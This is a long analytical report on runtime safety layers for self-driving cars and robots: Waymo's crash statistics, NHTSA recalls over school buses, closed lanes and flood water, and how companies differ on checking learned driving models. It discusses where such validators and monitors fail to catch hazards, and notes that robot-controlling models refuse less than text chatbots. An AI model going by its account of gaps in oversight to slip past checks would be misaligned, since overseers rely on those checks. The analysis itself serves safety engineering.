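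The models that Sun and colleagues tested refused far less often when they controlled a simulated robot than in text, so even a VLA that kept all its written refusals might not be safe. Engineers therefore can't use a backbone's record as a chatbot to predict how often the finished robot will refuse. This is a practical reason to add an outside check, even if they think highly of the backbone.

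## What crashes, recalls and safety statistics show

No company seems to have published figures comparing crashes on public roads with and without its safety layer. The evidence from deployment consists of crash totals and regulators' records of individual failures, and most of it concerns Waymo. Waymo's crash totals are very good, but many of the recorded failures involved hazards that a check on distance or speed alone would not have caught.

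### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison covers the 271.3 million miles that the robotaxis drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using federally required reports for its own cars and police data for human drivers.

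| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92 to 98% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The ranges in the table come from a similar calculation, an exact Poisson interval on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. This calculation treats the human crash rate as known, but Waymo's simulation indicates that uncertainty about that rate hardly widens the interval.

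The top row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had at the benchmark rate. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86%.

The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties, and Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most. It excludes freeways, so it cannot be used to compare Waymo with human drivers there. It includes drunk and tired drivers, and the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be harder to beat. For the any-injury row, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about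 74%. The other rows have no such correction, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

Peer reviewers have examined the method and an earlier set of results, but not the latest totals. Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's summary of that paper reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%.

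There is less independent research. Outsiders can recompute Waymo's figures, because the company releases the case numbers and mileage behind them. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared insurance claims, but in collaboration with Waymo. Analysts also object, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

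### Why the totals cannot isolate the safety layer

A robotaxi's crash rate reflects everything that helps it avoid crashes, including the driving model, the validator, lidar, maps, remote staff, the decision not to drive in a storm and the reactions of other drivers. The rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the validator contributes. Suppose one company's model would cause 6.7 injury crashes per million miles without a validator, and its validator prevents nine in ten of them. Another company's model would cause 0.67, and its validator prevents none. Both companies would report 0.67, which is Waymo's rate.

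Compared with the benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. Those front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes. Much of the difference may be because a robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. But needless braking by a safety layer would also cause crashes of this type, and the totals do not show how many followed a sudden stop by the robotaxi.

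The totals also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. An earlier edition of the same page, which covers Waymo's 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, also implies about three serious-injury crashes. That count apparently did not grow over the next 100 million miles, while the benchmark rose from 38 to 58. In the same six months, Waymo's cars drove into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, and one passed a school bus that was picking up children.

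### Barriers, a running child and flood water

Companies describe such failures in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo writes its own recall reports, so the causes in them are the company's account.

Waymo recalled its software earlier in 2025 after some robotaxis hit gates and chains, according to Briefly's *Waymo's robotaxi fleet is being recalled again*. A gate is among the easiest hazards to handle with a distance check, but a chain across a driveway is harder because it is thin enough for a perception system to miss.

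On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, with a crossing guard and other children nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge.

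If that is right, the main issue is the car's speed beforehand, and NHTSA is investigating whether it drove with appropriate caution. Suppose a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops after 4.5 metres if it was travelling at 7 m/s (about 16 mph), but hits the child at 8.7 m/s if it was travelling at 11 m/s (about 25 mph).

A speed check can enforce the lower speed, but it needs to be told when. Slowing to 7 m/s beside every parked vehicle would be impractical in a city. A map of schools and a clock would cover the usual drop-off times, but recognizing an unscheduled crowd of children would require software that can interpret the scene. NHTSA had not named a defect when it opened the investigation, and none of the later recalls discussed here concerns this collision.

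Flood water is also a physical hazard that the car first has to interpret. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. In response, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

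Once software has marked water as impassable, a distance check can treat the water's edge like a wall. Estimating the depth is harder, because a flooded road can look like one that is only wet. In this case, the car detected the danger but did not respond strongly enough.

### Closed lanes and an officer's signal

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company's June software update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

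On 5 November, three Waymo robotaxis entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its reason was that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

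Waymo stopped freeway service elsewhere too and filed another recall on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which involved a collision.

A check on distances would allow a car to drive between two cones when the gap is wide enough and the lane beyond is empty. Engineers could define a closed lane as a forbidden region, but the check would then depend on software that recognises the closure. Waymo's explanation also suggests a conflict between hazards, since a rule that keeps the car away from a stopped lorry could move it towards the cones unless another rule gives enough weight to avoiding the closed lane.

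A second recall filed the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May in which a robotaxi stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the robotaxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. A distance check could not have reacted to the other vehicle until it was visible, but continuing to obey the officer would have kept the robotaxi out of that vehicle's way.

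This is probably the recorded failure closest to inherited behaviour, because Waymo uses its Gemini-trained model to help interpret hand signals. But the car apparently interpreted the signal correctly, since it stopped. It failed to keep following the instruction after it lost sight of the officer. The public accounts do not identify the component responsible, so the crash is not good evidence about the backbone.

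### School buses and the check against traffic law

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes wrongly calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

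Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the school bus. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district wanted Waymo to suspend operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure compliance.

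A car can break this law while staying several metres away from the bus and every visible child. Waymo notes in the recall report that its systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout. The law requires more than avoiding visible pedestrians because a child may step out from out of sight. The rule is also unusually simple to program if the car knows the state of the bus's signals.

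Waymo says its validation layer checks trajectories against traffic law. Whatever checks were running did not prevent these violations, and the records do not include the reason. Waymo describes the fault and the remedy in the recall report but does not mention a validator. It published its statement about traffic law in August 2026, months after the update, and has not said which laws the layer covers or which software releases included it.

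The layer may have had no rule for school buses, used the same mistaken prediction as the planner, or contained an exception for cars that block a priority vehicle. Each problem would need a different fix, and no public document shows which explanation, if any, is correct. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the description "checks against traffic law" which violations the layer would stop.

In an incident after the update, a remote employee gave a car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes an unoccupied Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent an employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were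 still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

A validator that accepted the remote employee's answer as fact would have repeated the planner's mistake. A more cautious design would let the employee keep the car stopped, but not release it while the car's own cameras detected flashing lights. False detections would sometimes make such a car wait unnecessarily. The NTSB has not disclosed how Waymo's validator treats these answers.

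On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was examining 2,895 vehicles to see whether the 2025 update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The later incidents may not all have the original cause, since a person gave a wrong answer in the one on 12 January.

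### When a stopped car moves again

A fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. According to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the car's software mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over to get out of traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 6 metres.

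California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a crash. In Simplex terms, pulling over was the fallback and the roadside was the intended safe state. The car had already stopped, and pulling over was dangerous only because the woman was underneath it. A speed limit would have done little, since the car moved at no more than about 7 mph. A distance check would have needed sensors that covered the space under the car.

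The Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then passed them, and the one that stopped for the officer, also moved off too soon. Brakes can hold a car still, but software has to work out when the reason for stopping has passed. The Simplex theorems define recoverable states by quantities such as speed and distance, not by whether children are still boarding a bus or an officer's order still applies. Waiting indefinitely isn't a solution either. CBS News lists robotaxis that shut down during a San Francisco power outage among Waymo's recent problems.

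### The missing override rate

Waymo, NVIDIA and the humanoid makers do not appear to have published how often their safety layers override the policy. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* presents twelve criteria for deciding whether new software is ready for the road, but gives no such rate. California has for years collected disengagement reports from companies that test self-driving cars, but these cover test drivers taking over or the whole system disengaging, not the safety layer overriding the policy.

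Injury data on humanoids are scarcer still. There is no obvious public equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports for these robots, and the lawsuit against Figure contains allegations about a robot's strength but no injury count. Humanoids have also worked too few hours for even a perfect record to prove much. If Agility's robots had injured nobody in their 65,000 hours of operation, the true injury rate could still be as high as one per 22,000 hours or so, at 95% confidence, which is one injury in roughly eleven years of full-time work. Those robots also worked behind barriers, so the estimate might not hold for robots working alongside people.

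The table uses invented numbers to show what sorting overrides by cause could reveal about a change of backbone when everything else about the car stays the same.

| Reason for the override | Old backbone, per million miles | New backbone, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking or too small a gap | 50 | 46 |
| Too fast for a bend or a wet road | 20 | 19 |
| Reaction to an object that was not there | 3 | 12 |
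| Misread sign, signal or gesture | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 75 | 90 |

The bottom two causes rise fivefold, from 5 to 25, while ordinary driving errors become slightly less common. That pattern would suggest that the new backbone is responsible. The total rises by only a fifth, and engineers who looked only at that might attribute it to harder routes. Waymo's cars drove about 550,000 miles a day in the first half of 2026, so two days on each version would be enough to reveal this change in the causes.

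The company's response would then be evidence of how far it trusts the backbone. Adding checks on signs and gestures after such a rise would show a specific doubt, while relaxing them as the numbers fell would show growing trust. An outsider would also need to know whether the thresholds had changed, because a looser validator produces fewer overrides even if the driving hasn't improved. Engineers could replay rejected plans in simulation to estimate how many would have caused harm and how many the layer rejected needlessly.

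Even a complete log of overrides would omit hazards that the safety layer does not check for. If a validator had no rule for school buses, it would not override a car's plan to pass one illegally, so a fleet could repeatedly commit this violation and still have a very low override rate. To find such cases, a company has to compare the log with citations, complaints, remote-assistance records and reviews of ordinary trips, and count the dangerous plans that the layer approved.

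## How rival companies differ over a separate safety layer

Companies have not published override rates, but several have explained why they want a separate safety layer or would rather rely on the model. They disagree less than their slogans suggest. All of them use learned models to drive, and a system labeled "end-to-end" may still allow other components in the vehicle to intervene. They mainly disagree about whether a separate component should check the model's plan.

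### Why Waymo and NVIDIA want a separate layer

Waymo says it tried the same tools as its rivals and found that they had too few safety guardrails. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard "at the scale that we operate". He said that large models still hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a movement it has already made.

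The more miles a fleet drives, the more often rare mistakes happen. Waymo drives about 550,000 miles a day, so a mistake its model makes once in a million miles would happen about every other day. A test fleet that drives 1,000 miles a day might go nearly three years without encountering it. But Waymo has not published the standard or its test results, so outsiders can't tell how far the end-to-end systems fell short.

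In the August post, Waymo says it moved from many specialised models to a few large ones so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what matters, so it isn't defending hand-written driving rules in general. Its rivals take a similar view. Arm's summary of a podcast with Silvius Rus of Wayve, for example, contrasts deep learning with "brittle rule-based systems".

NVIDIA's argument is about proving that a car is safe. When it launched Halos, NVIDIA quoted Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, as saying that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". In compositional verification, engineers set a requirement for each component, test the components separately, and then show that the whole system is safe if each one meets its requirement. Suppose the detector must locate a pedestrian to within half a metre, and the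 planner must keep the car at least one and a half metres from the reported position. If both meet their requirements, the car will pass at least a metre from the pedestrian. A pure end-to-end network has no separate detector that engineers could test against the first requirement.

A validator restores one such boundary, because engineers can specify what it must reject without knowing how the network produced the trajectory. The validator still needs reliable information about the pedestrian. Pavone's objection would apply even to a network that drove perfectly, or to one never trained on text, so it is not evidence of distrust in a pretrained backbone. NVIDIA concedes that AI models can match human driving but adds that "regulators require more than performance".

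In *Compound AI*, GM is less confident in guardrails. It agrees that constraints around an end-to-end model improve safety, but finds that the model's decisions are still hard to interpret and the system is still hard to validate.

### The case for relying on the model

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, published a long defence of end-to-end driving. According to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Tesla considers separate modules for perception, prediction and planning cumbersome and limiting. One of Elluswamy's examples, reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the car can see clearly enough to know that nothing is coming. He argues that a person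 looking at the scene can easily weigh this trade-off, but a programmer would struggle to write it down.

The example also shows a possible drawback of a safety layer. A layer that strictly forbade driving in the oncoming lane would send the car through the puddle. To allow an exception, the layer would have to assess the view ahead, the depth of the water and the speed of possible traffic, which would require much of the driving model's ability.

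Elluswamy also appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more data and computing power tend to beat hand-engineered ones. Some supporters of written constraints accept this too. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, cites the lesson in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024) but concludes that developers still need to constrain the model.

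Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, objects to combining a rule-based stack with a learned one. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the combination can produce "the worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity. He gives no measurements, but the AEGIS filter suggests one way this could happen, since it sometimes moved a robot arm into positions unfamiliar to the arm's policy.

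In traffic, an unnecessary intervention can hurt someone. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox reported two such cases from April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver. According to Zoox, its software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the vehicle in Las Vegas, and four days later it wrongly predicted a collision in San Francisco. Each time, a motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Zoox does not identify which part of the software braked, so it is unclear whether a separate safety layer caused either crash.

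Kendall mainly argues that cars constantly meet situations nobody planned for, such as a road worker unrolling something across a pedestrian crossing. Wayve trains on data from many countries and vehicles so that its model can cope with such situations. In 2025 it showed journalists a Nissan driving in central Tokyo four months after it first drove in the city.

Wayve's results also suggest that written rules might help where traffic laws differ between countries. Kendall says that safety and comfort carried over almost unchanged from one country to another, while navigation, signs and local driving customs did not. After the move from Britain to the United States, the model needed hundreds of hours of extra data to come within 10% of its best performance. It then had to learn that the right turns it made at red lights in America were not allowed in Germany. A programmer could write that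 difference in a line of code, although the car would still have to recognise the light.

Kendall says that developers "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that they need a learned architecture that is also functionally safe. His concern is close to Thirumalai's, but Kendall wants to build safety into the learned system instead of surrounding it with hard constraints.

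Wayve's Lingo model can drive and talk about its driving. At the time of the interview, it ran only on computers outside the car, but Wayve expected NVIDIA's Thor chip to make an onboard version possible. Kendall says that adding language to pretraining gives the model better internal representations than images alone, so he seems to regard the knowledge in a backbone as an asset, at least for understanding scenes and explaining decisions.

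Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and robotaxis, responds to the problem of proof by claiming that its model is itself verifiable. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes an "end-to-end trained system" that is fully interpretable. Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, which covers an earlier version, describes the software as modular, with intermediate outputs people can interpret. If that is still true, Waabi's system is more like Waymo's, which also trains its parts together and produces explicit objects, than like a single network that outputs only steering commands.

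### What the "end-to-end" companies still check

Waabi gives the clearest account of a separate check among these three companies. In October 2025, its trucks completed runs on a closed course with nobody on board. According to Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025), the company first had to duplicate the trucks' power supply, computing, steering and brakes, and add a system that monitors faults and chooses a fallback. Until then, a person in the cab had watched the diagnostics, ready to take over and stop the truck if something looked wrong.

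The fault monitor is a safety layer that checks the health of the truck and its software. It can start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if a computer fails, but there may be no fault to detect when every component works and the model misjudges a gap in traffic. Waabi does not describe a component that checks each trajectory for such mistakes.

Wayve has published less. In a job advertisement titled *Safety System Engineer*, it seeks someone to analyse hazards, design a safety concept and decide on "decompositions". This probably refers to ASIL decomposition, which would mean that Wayve does not place every requirement on its driving network. Wayve does not name the components that would meet the rest in the advertisement.

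Wayve and Nissan plan a robotaxi with fully redundant systems, two Thor processors and support from NVIDIA's Halos, according to Simplify's *Head of Operational Safety*, a recruitment page that carries company news. Halos covers many products, so using it doesn't show that a classical stack can overrule Wayve's model. Wayve doesn't seem to have published a description of a runtime check on the model's trajectories.

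Tesla does not appear to have described a separate safety layer either. In customers' cars, the driver has to supervise and can take over. Cars sold new in the European Union must also have automatic emergency braking, but it is unclear how separate Tesla's version is from the driving network. A summary of Elluswamy's public remarks in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) reports him saying early in 2026 that the company's robotaxis in Austin ran without a safety driver. Unless an undisclosed component can override the network in those cars, Tesla relies more on a learned driving model than any other company discussed here.

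### Separate checks at Mobileye, Aurora and Zoox

Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, give one reason to distrust pure end-to-end training in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, which is that a network trained to predict what a human driver would do will prefer "common & incorrect" behaviour to "rare & correct" behaviour. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network that imitates them well will roll through too. More recordings of the same drivers won't correct this. Developers can use rewards to favour correct behaviour, as they do with chatbots, but Mobileye also enforces formal safe-distance rules, which its *Compound AI* (2025) describes as principles that "don't need to be learned". Because the rolling stop comes from driving data, it is a reason to check even a policy with an excellent backbone.

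Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue against feeding all sensors into one network. In their simplified mathematical model, radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard, and each gives a wrong answer with probability ε. Three separately trained systems that vote reach an error of about ε². A jointly trained network first learns to rely on the easy sensors. Because those sensors are rarely wrong, it then gets little training signal to learn from the camera, and its error stays near ε for a time proportional to 1/ε. If ε is one in 1,000, getting past this point would take joint training on the order of 1,000 times as long as learning from the camera alone. They built the example to exhibit the problem, and it doesn't show how often real driving networks have it.

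Voting works for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but three systems locating a lane may produce three different results. Mobileye's method for such cases is Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system proposes a lane, the guardian only checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies its own lane if the guardian rejects the primary's.

The combination can fail when the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, when the primary and the fallback are both wrong, or when the guardian rejects a correct proposal and the fallback is wrong. Every route requires two failures. If each system fails independently with probability ε, adding the cases without double counting gives

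3ε² − 2ε³,

the same as for a majority vote of three. With ε at one in 1,000, the result is about three in a million. The structure resembles Simplex, but it offers a low probability of failure instead of a proof, and that probability depends on the three systems failing independently. Mobileye even has a network that outputs control commands directly, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider acceptable as one redundant component among several.

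Like Waymo, Mobileye keeps slow reasoning away from urgent decisions. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company is developing a layer for understanding context, which will operate above the layer that computes trajectories.

Aurora's system learns judgement from expert drivers, while engineers encode requirements such as stopping at red lights as "invariants". Urmson explains why rules alone fail with the example of a motorway lane change, where a driver moving into a tight gap has to guess whether someone who slows slightly is making room. He does not say whether a separate checker enforces the invariants or whether they are part of the planner.

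Urmson predicted that companies with pure end-to-end systems would end up adding code to correct the output, for instance to make vehicles come to a full stop. If he is right, systems sold as "end-to-end" are unlikely to stay that way.

Zoox describes the most clearly separate checker. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026) includes an extra collision check that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), adds that this system processes raw sensor data with both interpretable geometric methods and deep learning. That should protect against some of the main system's perception errors better than a validator that reuses the main system's list of objects, although the checker and the main system may still rely on the same physical sensors.

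Even so, a check for collisions covers only part of what can go wrong. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis three weeks before it published the safety case, because one of them had missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and entered an area where a fire was still burning. Smoke is not a solid obstacle, but a car should avoid it because it can signal danger. Zoox also aims to be significantly safer than human drivers, but it has not published what "significantly" means or how its fleet performs against that target. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework is Zoox's own method, not an independent certification.

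### Trust in the model or the absence of a driver

The companies rarely discuss liability in these accounts, though Kendall briefly says that a carmaker can take liability for the drive with "eyes-off" systems. The liability column below is therefore based on who is supposed to be driving, and a court could divide the blame differently.

| | Automation | Who is probably liable for a driving error | Disclosed safety layer | Final authority over the trajectory |
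|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Level 4 | Company | Partly learned validator | Validator |
| NVIDIA, in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | Level 2 | Driver | Classical stack and rule-based guardrails | Driver |
| Tesla, customers' cars | Level 2 | Driver | No separate checker described | Driver |
| Tesla, Austin robotaxis | Reportedly no safety driver | Company | No separate checker described | Undisclosed |
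| Wayve, driver assistance | Level 2 | Driver | No trajectory checker described | Driver |
| Wayve and Nissan, planned robotaxi | Level 4 | Companies or fleet operator | Redundant hardware and NVIDIA Halos | Undisclosed |
| Waabi | Level 4, in development | Company | Fault monitor with fallback | Fault monitor after a fault; otherwise undisclosed |
| Mobileye | Level 2 to Level 4 | Driver at Level 2; carmaker or operator at Level 4 | Safe-distance rules, guardian and fallback | Driver at Level 2; guardian's choice at Level 4 |
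| Aurora | Level 4 trucks | Company | Traffic rules as invariants | Invariants on hard traffic rules |
| Zoox | Level 4 | Company | Collision checker with its own perception | Collision checker |

The absence of a driver is a good explanation for the fault monitors and duplicated hardware. Waabi added both when it removed the person from the cab, although it already considered its driving software highly capable. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) had likewise treated readiness for supervised operation and readiness for driverless operation as separate decisions. NVIDIA adds computers and sensors for Level 4 but keeps the same pair of software stacks. Waymo goes further and describes simply improving a driver-assistance system until it is driverless as a "false summit".

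Whether a vehicle has a human driver does not fully explain which companies add separate checks on driving judgement. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has both a supervising driver and a complete second driving system, while Tesla has described no separate checker for its driverless robotaxis. Aurora and Waabi both want trucks to run with nobody on board, but Aurora encodes traffic rules and Waabi emphasises a single verifiable model. The companies seem to differ in how much they trust learned driving.

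Company history may also explain some of these differences. NVIDIA had spent years on its classical stack before it added an end-to-end one, so keeping the old stack as a fallback took relatively little extra work. Wayve built its engineering around end-to-end learning from the start and would have had to create a second stack. Tesla's choice is more informative because it already had a conventional system. *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023) describes Tesla's plan to use a single network in place of learned components joined by many lines of code. That plan suggests confidence in learned driving, although Tesla could have kept some checks without advertising them.

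### What each company stands to gain

Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo wants from the industry favour Waymo, which has a head start in testing and driving data. If regulators required lidar, detailed maps and an independent validator, Waymo would already have them, while Tesla would have to change its cars. Waymo could still be right about safety despite this advantage.

NVIDIA sells the kind of protection it recommends. In *NVIDIA Unveils Halos*, McKay describes the company as positioning itself as a one-stop shop for carmakers, and NVIDIA says it aims to sell some components of its safety evaluation system. But it also profits from companies that rely more on the model. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reports that NVIDIA took part in a Wayve funding round, and Waabi names it as a partner. Running a large driving model beside a classical stack also takes more computing power,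 which NVIDIA sells.

Companies that rely more on the model can hope for a cheaper product. Kendall wants to supply the makers of the roughly 90 million cars built each year, without detailed maps or hardware retrofitted to each vehicle. Adding $500 of checking equipment to each car would cost a company that builds two million cars a year $1 billion annually. Wayve does accept some extra hardware. For eyes-off driving, Kendall favours cameras, radar and a front lidar, and puts their cost at under $2,000.

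Mobileye competes with companies on both sides, selling chips and driving systems based on its own safety rules. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its approach to Level 4 safety in May 2026. A month later, Mobileye announced its own robotaxi business in *Autonomous Driving*. Doubts about end-to-end driving help all of these businesses.

Statements against a company's own interest deserve more weight. Kendall sells end-to-end driving but admits that more data alone won't remove hallucinations. Urmson promotes written invariants but says that a purely logic-based approach "is bound to fail". Zoox, which built a separate collision checker, reported that its own software had braked for a collision that was not going to happen.
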